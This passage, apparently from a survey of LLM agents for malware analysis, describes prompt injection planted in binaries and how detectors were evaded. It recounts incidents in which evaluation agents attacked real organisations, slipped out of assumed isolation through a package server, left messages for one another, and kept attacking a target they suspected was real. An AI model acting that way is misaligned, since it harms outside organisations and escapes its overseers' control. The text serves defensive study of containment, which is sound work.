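The autonomous version of PentestGPT relies on such fixed rules throughout. Lovelace and colleagues describe two LLM roles, a Supervisor and an Executor, with a controller between them. The Executor chooses commands and interprets their output, so it does much more than the human executor in the older version. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The Supervisor reads an extract from the stored record and either selects one task or proposes that the work is complete. It can add only one new task at a time, and must select that task immediately.
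2. The controller checks the proposal, for example whether the task is within scope and whether the tasks it depends on are finished. It then passes the task to the Executor.
3. The Executor does the task in a fresh session and returns its observations.
4. The controller compares the observations with the actual output and stores only those that pass.

To pass, an observation must be an exact, unbroken slice of real command or tool output. Suppose a debugger prints the following line for the invented sample:

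```
0x5581c0: "update.example.net"
```

If the debugger printed `update.example.net`, the Executor can record it. The controller rejects the observation if the Executor writes `updates.example.net` or reports an address that the debugger never printed. This keeps invented tool output out of the record, even if it would convince another LLM.

The rule proves where the text came from, but the text may still be wrong. SentinelOne's incorrect path, `/api/req_res`, was an exact substring of Radare2's output and would have passed. A hostile sample could also print a false address, which the Executor could copy perfectly. The rule also doesn't ensure that the agent understands what it copies. The older PentestGPT, for example, mistook a web path for a location in memory.

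Rules can also contain mistakes. An early version of the controller rejected tasks with instructions such as "do not read the flag" because it treated the mention of reading the flag as a request to do it. Lovelace and colleagues corrected the rule. A developer can at least reproduce an error like this and test the fix, whereas an LLM reviewer may make a mistake in one run and not in the next.

The autonomous PentestGPT solved all three benchmark machines. On a longer fourth target, it kept dividing its work on the same two exposed services into smaller tasks and never broke in. Each task followed new, properly recorded evidence, so the evidence rule rejected none of them. Recognising that the whole approach had stalled would have required judging the plan itself.

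### Testing a claim by running the program

A claim about a program's behaviour can sometimes be tested on the program itself. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for data layouts, which describe how a program arranges related values in memory. Decompiled code may show that a function reads eight bytes from a certain position, but not whether those bytes are a number or a pointer (the address of other data). An LLM can suggest a plausible layout that is completely wrong.

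LOHRE uses four agents to propose and test layouts:

1. The Executor Agent reads the decompiled function and proposes a layout. It gives each field a confidence score, which cannot exceed 0.5 before a test.
2. The Knowledge Base Agent compares the layout with those found in other functions of the same program and merges compatible ones.
3. The Coordination Agent selects the field with the lowest score.
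4. The Test Case Agent writes two inputs that differ only in that field. One might contain a pointer, and the other a number of the same size.
5. The Executor Agent runs the function on both inputs in an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer. It compares the two runs and updates the layout and the scores.

The process repeats until every relevant score reaches 0.9 or the function has had 20 tests. To compare two runs, LOHRE first measures how far each one got:

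```
depth      = distinct code blocks reached + external calls made
difference = depth with the alternative input - depth with the original input
```

A positive difference favours the alternative over the original. The reasoning is that many functions check their input early, so an input with the wrong layout is likely to fail sooner.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that searches a table. When the uncertain field held a pointer, the function found an entry and finished normally. When the field held a number, the function used the number as an address and crashed. Suppose the first run reached 14 blocks and made two external calls, while the second reached five blocks and made none. The depths would be 16 and 5, and the difference of −11 would favour the pointer.

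Depth can be misleading because a wrong input sometimes triggers a long error-handling routine. On the main benchmark, 9.7% of incorrect alternatives reached a greater depth than the original, and another 28.0% reached the same depth. LOHRE therefore also gives the Executor Agent information about how the program used the value. If the program used it as an address, it is probably a pointer, regardless of depth.

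The tests made a large difference to accuracy. The figures below show the share of layouts that LOHRE recovered with the correct size and field types.

| Version of LOHRE | RealType, the main benchmark | Windows system functions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.85% | 35.6% |
| Without execution tests | 19.28% | 9.2% |
| Without sharing layouts between functions | 41.03% | 10.0% |
| With full execution records instead of short summaries | 30.33% | 14.3% |

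On the most heavily optimised part of RealType, LOHRE recovered 56.1% of layouts, while a single agent with the same LLM and tools, including the emulator, recovered only 21.6%. LOHRE's advantage came from its whole workflow, including regular tests of the least certain field and short summaries of the results.

Even so, LOHRE got more than 40% of the RealType layouts wrong. The emulator failed in 16.2% of RealType cases, leaving only untested guesses. Running a function also reveals little about fields it never uses. An LLM chooses the tests and sets the confidence scores, too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by LLMs repeated the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. LOHRE's emulator can show which of two suggested types fits better, but the correct type has to be among the suggestions.

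Execution tests also need a safe place to run. Like all dynamic analysis, they cover only the conditions of each run, and a malicious program may behave differently when it detects an emulator.

### Who notices a dead end and who ends the run

All five systems assign planning and interpretation to particular agents. They differ more in how they handle the other three jobs.

| System | What limits commands before they run | What can notice a dead end | What ends the run |
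|---|---|---|---|
| HackSynth | The container and its firewall | Planner, from the summary | The flag or the step limit |
| CHASE | A small set of tools for each Worker | Supervisor, when it revises the plan | Supervisor or a time limit |
| SentinelOne's pipeline | Fixed scripts that extract the data | Orchestrator | The end of a fixed sequence |
| Autonomous PentestGPT | Controller, which checks each task | Supervisor | Controller, after the Supervisor proposes completion, or a limit on decisions |
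| LOHRE | An emulator and fixed tools | Executor Agent, if a test stops too early | Coordination Agent, at the required confidence, or the test limit |

Every system relies on an LLM to notice a dead end, but in one case that SentinelOne describes, a person had to step in. A timeout silently killed the report-writing agent, and the Orchestrator restarted it only after the person pointed out that the report had not arrived. Recovery was quick because the Orchestrator still had all the findings.

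A controller could easily detect a missing report, but a rule for detecting an analysis that keeps producing true but useless facts is much harder to write.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Adding more LLM checkers seems an obvious way to compensate for one checker's mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents read the decompiled code of a dangerous sample, and each misses the danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

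```
0.20 x 0.20 x 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%
```

Now suppose that in 15% of cases an artefact of their shared decompiler hides the dangerous code from all three. Each agent still misses 20% overall. In the remaining 85% of cases, therefore, each must have a lower miss rate, p:

```
0.15 + 0.85p = 0.20, so p is about 0.059
all three miss = 0.15 + 0.85 x p x p x p = about 0.150, or 15.0%
```

All three now miss the danger about 19 times as often as before, although each agent is exactly as accurate as it was. A majority vote, in which the danger gets through if at least two agents miss it, also suffers:

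| What lets the danger through | Independent errors | Shared decompiler artefact |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, working alone, misses it | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| At least two of three miss it | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| All three miss it | 0.8% | 15.0% |

Adding agents can't push the figures in the last column below 15%, because the artefact would mislead them too. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters in the same way, with a chance of a shared failure that raises all their error rates.

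*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a general formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

```
effective votes = N / (1 + (N - 1) x r)
```

Here N is the number of voters and r is the correlation between any two votes, from 0 for unrelated votes to 1 for identical ones. In the example, r is about 0.71, so three agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.4. The formula describes how much the vote count varies and doesn't directly give the chance of a miss, but it shows that the extra agents add little.

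The 15% is invented, and the real figure for decompiled malware could be much lower or higher. Evidence from other tasks suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

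Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. An LLM reviewer in a malware pipeline could similarly approve a false explanation that it would have produced itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part in it. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Legal questions are very different from decompiled code, so the exact figures don't carry over.

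### Voting on whether to run a sample

Radey and colleagues argue that hybrid agents need stronger reasoning to avoid executing malicious code, and that current systems lack "a voting infrastructure" and safety checks for this. They don't say how many agents should vote, what information each should receive or how many votes a command would need. When they later list research directions for hybrid agents, they discuss endless tool calls but not voting.

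A vote would help most with random slips. If an LLM overlooks a suspicious function in one reading but finds it in most others, three separate readings are better than one. But before the first run, nobody has seen what the sample does, so all the voters must rely on static analysis. If they also use the same decompiler, a majority vote in the example above reduces missed dangers only from 20% to 15.8%, and it requires three readings instead of one.

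An attacker can make this worse by causing the shared error deliberately. Radey and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues, who designed machine instructions that analysis tools misinterpret. An attacker who knows that every voter reads Ghidra's output can look for code that Ghidra misinterprets, and the resulting error might affect every voter each time they analyse that sample.

Letting any single agent block a command is safer than a majority vote, but it causes more false alarms. If each agent wrongly objects to 10% of harmless commands and their errors are independent, three agents will together block 27% of them. A fully autonomous design has no person to review the blocked commands, so the system itself has to decide what to do with them.

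Changing what one of the checkers looks at is more effective. Suppose a test in an isolated emulator replaces the third agent, and that it also misses 20% of dangers but isn't affected by the decompiler artefact. The two remaining agents both miss the danger 15.3% of the time, so all three checks miss it in about 3.1% of cases (0.153 × 0.20). This assumes that the emulator's errors are independent of the agents' errors, which would be false if, for example, the sample both confused the decompiler and hid its behaviour from the emulator.

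Agents do not need to vote on questions that code can check. The controller can check the machine's settings to see whether the sample is about to run in a sandbox, and it should refuse to run it anywhere else, even if every agent votes in favour. Agents can vote on less certain questions, such as what a function does or which part of the sample to examine next.

For those questions, the voters should answer before seeing one another's answers, and should preferably use different models and decompilers. Developers can measure shared errors by giving the voters samples whose behaviour is already known and counting how often all of them miss the same thing. If that happens far more often than their individual error rates would predict, adding another similar voter will help little.

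## Keeping the analysed program and the agent contained

Analysing the invented sample can cause harm in three ways. The agent may run the sample outside a sandbox. Text inside the sample may mislead the agent into proposing something unsafe or reporting something false. Or the agent may go beyond its task without prompting from the sample, for example by trying to break into the server at the decrypted address.

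A defence against one risk may do nothing about another. An agent in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still conclude that a dangerous sample is harmless, and an analyst who trusts its report may then release the sample onto a real network.

### Running the sample in the wrong place

The debug session that a reviewer refused in r2ai was this kind of mistake, an ordinary command on the wrong machine. An approver can stop such a command if the request shows where it will run. An executor will run it on whatever machine they are using. If that is a work laptop, the sample can reach the laptop's documents, saved passwords and connection to the employer's network, so involving a person has moved the risk to that person's machine. A fully autonomous design runs the command on the machine where somebody installed the agent, so its safety depends on decisions made before the run.

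Radey and colleagues reviewed the code of existing agents and found that they commonly let the model run any command. Their examples are EnIGMA+, HackSynth and the coding agent SWE-agent. EnIGMA+ gives the model an unrestricted debugger command, which also gives it shell access because GDB can open a shell. HackSynth runs shell commands without validating them. Neither system treats a command that deletes every file the agent can reach differently from one that prints a register. Reverse-engineering tools often need root access (full administrative rights), which makes a bad command more damaging.

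Broad access is useful in capture-the-flag challenges, where there is little to damage, but it is much riskier on an analyst's computer.

However, limiting the agent's commands would not by itself make dynamic analysis safe. Suppose a controller let the agent use GDB only to set breakpoints, continue execution and read memory. As soon as the agent continued past a breakpoint, the sample's own code would run with all the rights of the account that started it. Only the machine running the sample can contain it, because the command limits apply only to the agent.

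General-purpose safety filters aren't enough either. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) argues that existing guardrails were designed for chatbots. They assume that a person is supervising, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. An autonomous agent that reads hostile programs and runs commands violates all three assumptions.

### From a predicted attack to measured ones

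Prompt injection is text in the analysed material that a model treats as an instruction. Radey and colleagues predicted that somebody could write a program that takes control of the host machine by exploiting an agent that has no limits on the commands it can run. They proposed this attack as a subject for research but did not build such a program.

Attackers have since made less ambitious attempts, and *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites three that security companies reported. One, the malicious program macOS.Gaslight, contains about 3.5 KB of fake system messages, which SentinelLABS described as an attempt to steer LLM-assisted analysis away from the program. Check Point found the second, a malware prototype, and Socket found the third, a set of software packages. These cases show what attackers want but not how often they succeed.

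To measure that, Santos-Grueiro built pairs of harmless Linux programs. Both programs in a pair passed the same behaviour checks, but one contained misleading material, so any difference in the model's response came from what it read, not from what the program did. The main experiment tested 20 programs with two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 40 cases.

When the system mixed the program's text with the rest of the model's context, the models proposed the unsafe action planted in the program in 35 of 40 cases. They never proposed it for the clean versions. Presenting the program's text only as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced the unsafe proposals to 15, still more than a third of the cases.

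Santos-Grueiro then added a check outside the model, called Tool Authorization, which compares each proposed action with a list of permitted tools, limits on their arguments and resources, and the permissions granted by the analyst. The check blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed the action in all 40 cases where the same request came from the analyst. The sample's text still influenced the model but couldn't authorise any action.

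In other experiments, such attacks succeeded far less often than 35 times out of 40. In a larger exploratory study with 30 programs and four models, the models without any protection accepted the planted target in 38 of 480 relevant cases (7.9%). In a later experiment with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and real analysis tools, the planted text reached the model in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The success rate depends on the attack and on how the system presents the text.

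These experiments measured unsafe proposals in short, controlled tasks. None tested an agent with unrestricted tools on a long analysis, so none confirms the prediction that a program will take over its host.

### False findings that look well supported

A sample can mislead the agent without getting a harmful command past the approver. If the invented sample contains text that persuades the agent to skip its network checks, the approver will see and approve a series of harmless requests to decompile functions and list strings, but will never see the request that should have revealed the connection.

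An executor is in much the same position, even if the planted text appears on the screen. In a fully autonomous design, the false finding goes straight into the record that later steps depend on. An exact-quotation rule like the one in the autonomous PentestGPT would let it through.

False findings become more convincing when several tools repeat them. Suppose an attacker adds the name of a password-stealing feature to the invented sample, which has no such feature. Ghidra, r2pipe (an interface to Radare2) and angr (another toolkit for analysing compiled programs) all display the text. Their outputs are accurate, but an agent that treats them as three pieces of evidence has counted the same text three times.

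Santos-Grueiro tested this with 16 new programs and the same two models, giving 32 cases. Support Gate, a basic check for whether a claim has enough supporting records of the right type, confirmed the false claim in all 32 cases in which the model's report combined the three tools.

A stricter check, Provenance Gate, first grouped records that came from the same source and then applied the same threshold. In outline, for the invented example:

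```
claim:                        the sample steals passwords
records cited:                3 (Ghidra, r2pipe, angr)
separate sources in sample:   1
support counted:              1, so the claim remains unconfirmed
```

Provenance Gate confirmed all 32 properly supported claims and none of the 32 false ones. Both checks ran on identical reports, so the grouping alone explains the difference.

Grouping records by location in the program worked in only half the cases. In the other 16, the records came from different places but shared an origin, which the system had to trace to recognise the connection. It could do so because software outside the model had recorded where each item came from. Provenance Gate cannot find unrecorded connections, and it doesn't prove that the remaining sources are independent. Some ordinary mistakes also remained, with a confirmed false claim in six of the 32 reports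 on clean programs.

Using only one tool is not an obvious solution. With a single tool, Support Gate confirmed none of the false claims. It confirmed all 16 true claims with Ghidra, but only nine with r2pipe and five with angr.

A false claim can also return after a check has rejected it. In all 32 combined reports, a free-text field repeated the false claim even though Provenance Gate had not confirmed it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having ordinary code write the final report using only the checked records. Without that step, an analyst might have read the claim in the summary without noticing that it was unconfirmed.

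### Trying to detect the text first

A system could instead look for prompt injection before the model reads the sample. Crawford and McClure (2026) tested two such detectors in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*. Their agent combined Ghidra with a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, and their 20 adversarial programs made it describe a different program from the one it was given.

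The simpler detector searched for formatting typical of these attacks. It produced no false alarms in the test set but found only 60% of the malicious text. When the attacks' formatting was changed slightly, it flagged none of the 20 altered programs. Eight of those programs still misled Qwen3-8B, and ten misled a larger model, OSS-120B.

The other detector was a neural network trained on examples of normal and malicious tool output. It found all the malicious text in the test set, although about one in six of its alarms was false. Given the strings extracted from each of the 20 adversarial programs, it flagged every program, including the versions with altered formatting. But it flagged only 15 of the 24 decompiled functions that contained an attack.

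These attacks were not designed to evade the neural network. When Crawford and McClure optimised new attacks against it, they found text that evaded the detector and misled the agent for 13 of the 20 programs, even though the detector read the decompiled functions. Attacks on the detector that read only the extracted strings succeeded on more programs, although the paper reports success on all 20 in one place and two failures in another.

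A detector is therefore useful against attacks that resemble known ones, and an alarm is important information about the sample. But a sample may pass because its author tested it against the same detector. The study also used short programs like those in beginners' C courses, and a detector might produce more false alarms on large commercial software.

### Misleading text in a team of agents

When agents communicate, misleading text can spread from one to another. Radey and colleagues base part of their prediction on *Multi-agent systems execute arbitrary malicious code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), which showed that attackers can get such systems to run harmful code. The concern applies to any team in which one agent reads hostile material and another runs commands, although the paper was not about compiled samples.

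Suppose the agent that reads the invented sample repeats a demand from the planted text in its summary. The agent that controls the debugger then receives the demand from another agent rather than directly from the sample. Unless the system records where the demand came from, nothing marks it as untrusted. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath similarly warn that communication and shared memory between agents create new routes for attack.

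The debugging agent could refuse the demand, but that would depend on another LLM's judgement. A more reliable system would label every finding with its original source and keep that label through each summary. The controller could then see that the demand began in the sample, however many agents had repeated it.

### Agents that reached real organisations

In 2026, several developers disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets and ran without some of the safeguards in released products, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a malware-analysis agent would exceed its task. But the people who set up the test machines made mistakes that could happen in any malware laboratory.

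Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest mistake. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems.

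Anthropic later counted four such incidents, all involving the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests with that partner, Irregular. Irregular stressed that this was not a sandbox escape. That distinction should not reassure an analyst who relies on a sandbox, because a model can reach outside systems without escaping if its machine is already connected to them.

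OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a less obvious failure. OpenAI had turned off internet access for many of its sandboxes but let them reach a shared server that supplied software packages and had its own internet access. Agents used the server to reach the internet, which disproved the assumption that a machine without a direct connection was isolated. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

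Not every incident began with a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gave a model internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions online. Disconnecting the network would have prevented this, but the testers wanted the agent to have a real attacker's tools. A malware analyst makes a similar choice when letting a sample contact its real server.

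Relying on the model to notice the problem would be unwise. In Anthropic's incidents, one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real. Another correctly suspected that it was on the internet but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. The newest of the three stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

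An approver might have stopped some of these attacks, because a command aimed at an unfamiliar company is easier to question than a line of decompiled code. But the people running Anthropic's tests also thought the machines were offline, and an approver who believed the same could reasonably have taken the target for part of the exercise. The network status in an approval request must therefore come from a test of the machine, not from the experiment plan.

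A human executor would have run the commands from a machine with its own network connection and perhaps passwords for real systems. Typing each command would have slowed the agent, but a single command can do a lot of damage. A fully autonomous design has no such delay and continues until it finishes or another control stops it.

### Seven defences and what gets past them

The defences below start with those enforced by the machine, because they work even if the model behaves badly. All the defences work together, and each is incomplete on its own.

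The analysis should run on a disposable machine, as with REMnux, preferably a virtual one. A container is less separate from the host because it shares the host's kernel. But neither a container nor a virtual machine prevents damage over a network, and a sample may exploit a flaw in the software that separates it from the host. Deleting the machine also doesn't correct a false conclusion already in the report.

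The machine should hold no saved passwords, keys for other servers or other credentials, and should have no access to company accounts. The LLM API key should stay with the controller on a different machine. Then, if the network restrictions fail, the sample has less to steal and the agent has less access to misuse. An agent can still find credentials elsewhere, as in OpenAI's incident, where agents found Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet.

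The machine should also have no network connection, or only a simulated one. A simulated network reveals more because it answers the sample from inside the isolated environment, so the analyst can record the first message the sample sends. But if the sample needs a particular reply before it does anything else, the simulation may not supply it, and some of the sample's behaviour will stay hidden.

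A simulated network also makes it harder for an agent to recognise a real one. Anthropic's models had reason to treat realistic targets as part of the exercise. The block on outside connections must therefore work whether the model treats its surroundings as real or simulated. Before each run, software should try to reach outside addresses from the analysis machine, and the run should start only if none answers. Somebody should also list every service the machine can reach, such as package servers and shared storage, and check what those services can reach. Testing only direct connections could have missed the route through OpenAI's package server.

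Next come narrow, typed tools. A typed tool accepts only particular kinds of information, such as an address and a time limit, instead of any text the model writes. To read the address in the invented sample, the agent might submit this request:

```
tool:        run_until
address:     0x401a3c
time limit:  30 seconds
purpose:     read the decrypted network address
based on:    record 14, the decompiled main function
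```

A general shell tool could do the same job, but software would have to determine what an arbitrary command would do. Here it needs to check only a few values. The requests in Santos-Grueiro's experiments had a similar form. The system did not permit shell access, unlimited changes to files, or program paths or network destinations chosen by the sample's author.

Narrow tools can get in the way of legitimate work, because real samples sometimes require a debugger command that nobody anticipated. Developers may respond by adding a tool that runs anything, as EnIGMA+ and the REMnux server do, but this removes most of the benefit of the narrow tools. Adding another narrow tool, or asking a person to approve the unusual command, would be safer. Narrow tools still need to run on the isolated machine.

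Software outside the model must enforce the limits. A prompt telling the model never to run the sample elsewhere can't enforce anything, because it is only text, and the sample can add its own text to what the model reads. The controller should refuse any request that breaks a limit, whatever explanation the model gives. Santos-Grueiro's Tool Authorization worked this way.

However, a controller enforces only the rules it has. It may correctly allow the agent to read a function but be unable to detect that the agent has misunderstood it. In Santos-Grueiro's test with legitimate requests from the analyst, the system authorised all 40, but only eight of the analyses met the test's standard for success. An incorrect rule also fails every time until somebody notices.

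Logs help people notice containment problems. They should record as separate events what the model proposed, what the controller allowed and what ran, because the three may differ. They should also record the network connections the machine attempted. The analyst should store the logs where neither the sample nor the agent can change them.

A log can't stop an agent unless something checks it during the run and can act on what it finds. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. It says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. At OpenAI, one team had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were. AISI's *Building a more secure environment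 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes the institute made before resuming most of its tests. Software can watch for simple signs of trouble, such as any connection to an outside address, and stop the run immediately. An LLM can look for less obvious signs, but the sample may have put text in the log to mislead it.

After each run, the analyst should restore the machine to a clean state. This removes anything the sample installed and prevents it from affecting the analysis of the next sample. But it doesn't remove data stored outside the machine. In OpenAI's case, agents left messages for one another on the shared package server, so resetting only the sandboxes would not have removed them. Rebuilding the server did remove the messages, but agents soon found another way to leave them there.

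An agent's notes can also outlast the machine. Suppose the first analysis of the invented sample records an unproven suspicion that it steals passwords. If only the words "steals passwords" carry over to the next session, the agent may treat the suspicion as fact. Santos-Grueiro's system stored each claim with its status and source, and all 16 stored suspicions kept their status when retrieved. No model tried to present one as confirmed without new evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether the system would have refused. Deleting all notes after each run would avoid the problem, but the agent would have to repeat correct work.

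## Timing, endless analysis and when to stop

An agent can read decompiled code slowly without learning less from it, because the code doesn't change in the meantime. A running program keeps changing, and it can measure how long a debugger has paused it. An agent that needs a model call for each debugger command is slow enough for a hostile sample to detect the delay.

### Two seconds on the sample's clock

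The invented sample exits if more than two seconds pass before its time check. Suppose a model turn takes 10 seconds and a person's approval adds 30. The agent pauses the sample after decryption and uses one turn to print the address. It uses another turn to let the sample continue, so that it can observe what the sample sends to the server.

```
fully autonomous:  2 turns x 10 seconds        = 20 seconds
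with an approver:  2 turns x (10 + 30) seconds = 80 seconds
sample's limit:                                   2 seconds
```

Both designs get the address, but the sample then exits at the time check, so neither finds out what the sample would have sent. Human approval made the supervised agent's delay four times as long as the autonomous agent's. This difference would matter more with a 60-second limit, which the autonomous agent would meet and the supervised one would not. Faster models can't remove the delay caused by a person reading each command while the sample is paused.

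Radey and colleagues add that an LLM's response time varies, so an agent may trigger a timeout or miss an interaction without anybody realising. An analyst who assumes the run was normal may then draw the wrong conclusion. *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* (2025) describes timing checks of this kind in Android packers, tools that hide an app's real code until it runs.

Asking the LLM to predict what the program would do, instead of running it, avoids timing problems, but the predictions are poor. *InspectCoder* (2025), which concerns agents that repair code with a debugger, tried replacing the debugger with an LLM that simulated its output, but the models of the time couldn't do this reliably.

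### Three ways around the delay

The simplest remedy is to script the whole run in advance. The approval request shown earlier does this in a single GDB command. With one more instruction to continue, the sample would reach its time check within milliseconds. The approver can take half an hour to review the script because the sample hasn't started yet. But if the sample does something the script doesn't handle, the agent has to restore the machine, write a new script and start again.

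Another remedy is to control the clock that the sample reads. Radey and colleagues suggest a tool that automatically subtracts the agent's thinking time:

```
time reported to sample = real time - time spent paused
                        = 80.003 seconds - 80 seconds = 0.003 seconds
```

They propose this tool but did not build it, and note that it would need precise hooks, meaning code that intercepts the sample's requests for the time. A sample can bypass a hook by reading a processor counter instead of calling the operating system. Some of the Android packers also look for hooked functions and restore the originals.

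The agent can also record a run and study the recording later, at its own pace. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (2025) tested a debugging agent that works from recordings of ordinary programs. Recordings leave things out, and when an LLM filled in missing links between values, the agent's success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Both versions used recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that recording beats live debugging. Recording also slows the program, which might trigger a strict time check.

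### Rules that skip the check

If the agent can find the check, it can make the sandbox skip it. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) presents ABLE, which uses LLMs to write rules that do this. Each rule contains short patterns of machine code and an action, such as skipping an instruction. The sandbox's debugger takes the action when the sample reaches matching code. The LLM works between runs, so the sample can't measure the time the LLM takes.

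One of their examples is StealC, malware that steals information. It checks the computer's memory and language settings, then exits if the date is later than 2 April 2023. An ordinary sandbox run today would end there, before StealC contacts its server. ABLE handles such a sample as follows:

1. The sandbox runs the sample at least four times without any rules. ABLE keeps the run with the most recorded behaviours as its baseline.
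2. The LLM reads the instructions that led to the early exit and writes a rule.
3. Ordinary code corrects formatting mistakes and rejects unusable rules.
4. The sandbox runs the sample with the rule for at most 200 seconds.
5. If the rule fails, the LLM receives feedback and revises it, up to a total of three attempts.

An attempt succeeds only if the rule matches, the sample doesn't crash, and the sandbox records at least one behaviour not in the baseline. Otherwise, the LLM gets feedback that depends on the failure. After a crash, it gets the debugger log and instructions to choose a safer place nearby. If the rule matched but the sandbox recorded no new behaviour, the LLM should aim closer to the check. If the rule never matched, it should extend the pattern or pick different code.

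Sui and colleagues tested 334 evasive Windows samples with 16 combinations of four small, openly available models and four prompt styles. The table shows how many samples had succeeded after each attempt.

| Models and prompts | First attempt | By the second | By the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 combinations together | 186 | 251 | 264 (79%) |
| Qwen3-8B with all four prompts | 80 | 147 | 174 (52%) |
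| Best single combination | 33 | 67 | 92 (28%) |

The later attempts contributed 78 of the 264 successes, or 29.5%, and nearly tripled the successes of the best single combination. Sui and colleagues credit execution feedback for the gain, but they did not test extra attempts without feedback, so some of the gain may simply come from trying again.

The 79% also needs a cautious reading because the experiment used 13,778 sandbox runs, about 41 per sample, which gave chance differences many opportunities to appear. The threshold of one new behaviour is also low. The most common new behaviour, seen in 109 samples, was a query about the keyboard layout. Malware may make that query just to guess which country it is in, so these samples may only have reached their next check. Other results were more substantial. For example, when a rule skipped the time check in one malware installer, the sandbox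 recorded the installer deleting more than ten suspicious program files.

### Samples without a server

Some samples do nothing because no control server responds to them. Malware on routers and cameras often waits for commands from such a server, which its operators may shut down within a short time.

*LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (Hasui, Matsugaya et al., 2026) describes using an LLM to build the missing server. The LLM first read the decompiled code in Ghidra and described the messages the malware expected, then wrote a Python server from that description. The researchers redirected the sample's traffic to this server on a closed network without having to alter the sample.

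They tested the method on Mirai, a well-known family whose source code leaked in 2016. The LLM got all 20 items of the message format right. Commands from the new server fully reproduced seven of Mirai's ten types of attack and partly reproduced another. The other two did not appear, probably because the closed network lacked the DNS server and web server they needed.

Because the LLM might have remembered Mirai from its training data, Hasui and colleagues changed the encryption key, server address, opening message and all ten attack codes and repeated the test. The LLM eventually found every new value, and the attack results were the same. This rules out the LLM having copied the old values from memory, although knowledge of Mirai's general structure may still have helped.

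The LLM couldn't find the new opening message until the researchers gave its Ghidra connection a tool for reading raw bytes at an address. People diagnosed that failure, whereas ABLE automatically sends the result of each failed run back to the LLM. An older system by Darki and colleagues, which Hasui and colleagues cite, adapts its replies to the malware's responses. It got about 79% of 3,024 samples to start attacking or spreading. That is much broader evidence for learning from execution, though Hasui and colleagues argue that such a system recovers a less complete description of the messages.

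Their own study covered one malware family, observed each attack for 10 seconds and did not compare the time needed with manual work.

### Hardware that is hard to imitate

Hasui and colleagues also compiled Mirai for ordinary x86 processors, which they could do because they had the source code. Much of this malware targets the MIPS and ARM processors found in small devices, so an analyst with only a compiled router program has to emulate the router.

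Emulating the processor may not be enough. If the program waits for a signal from a radio chip the emulator doesn't imitate, it may hang or crash before it does anything interesting. Radey and colleagues found that almost all agents work on desktop systems, using Docker or the emulator QEMU, and they knew of none that analysed such small devices. They propose a tool that would simulate more of the hardware, perhaps based on the simulator Gem5, but say the technology doesn't exist yet.

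Malware can also check for missing hardware on purpose. Sui and colleagues describe samples that query Windows about fans and temperature sensors, because a virtual machine often returns an empty result. They ran a public collection of 228 evasion checks against four major sandboxes, and 17 evaded at least one sandbox.

### Analysis that never ends

Radey and colleagues warn that an agent may fixate for hours on a part of a program that a person would recognise as unimportant. They expect attackers to exploit this with obfuscation designed to waste an agent's time, for example by making it follow a long chain of steps to recover one piece of information.

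Suppose the invented sample hid the address under 1,000 layers of encryption. An agent that spent one 10-second turn on each layer would need almost three hours. An agent that noticed the pattern could write a short loop and finish in seconds, so the sample's author would try to make each layer look different.

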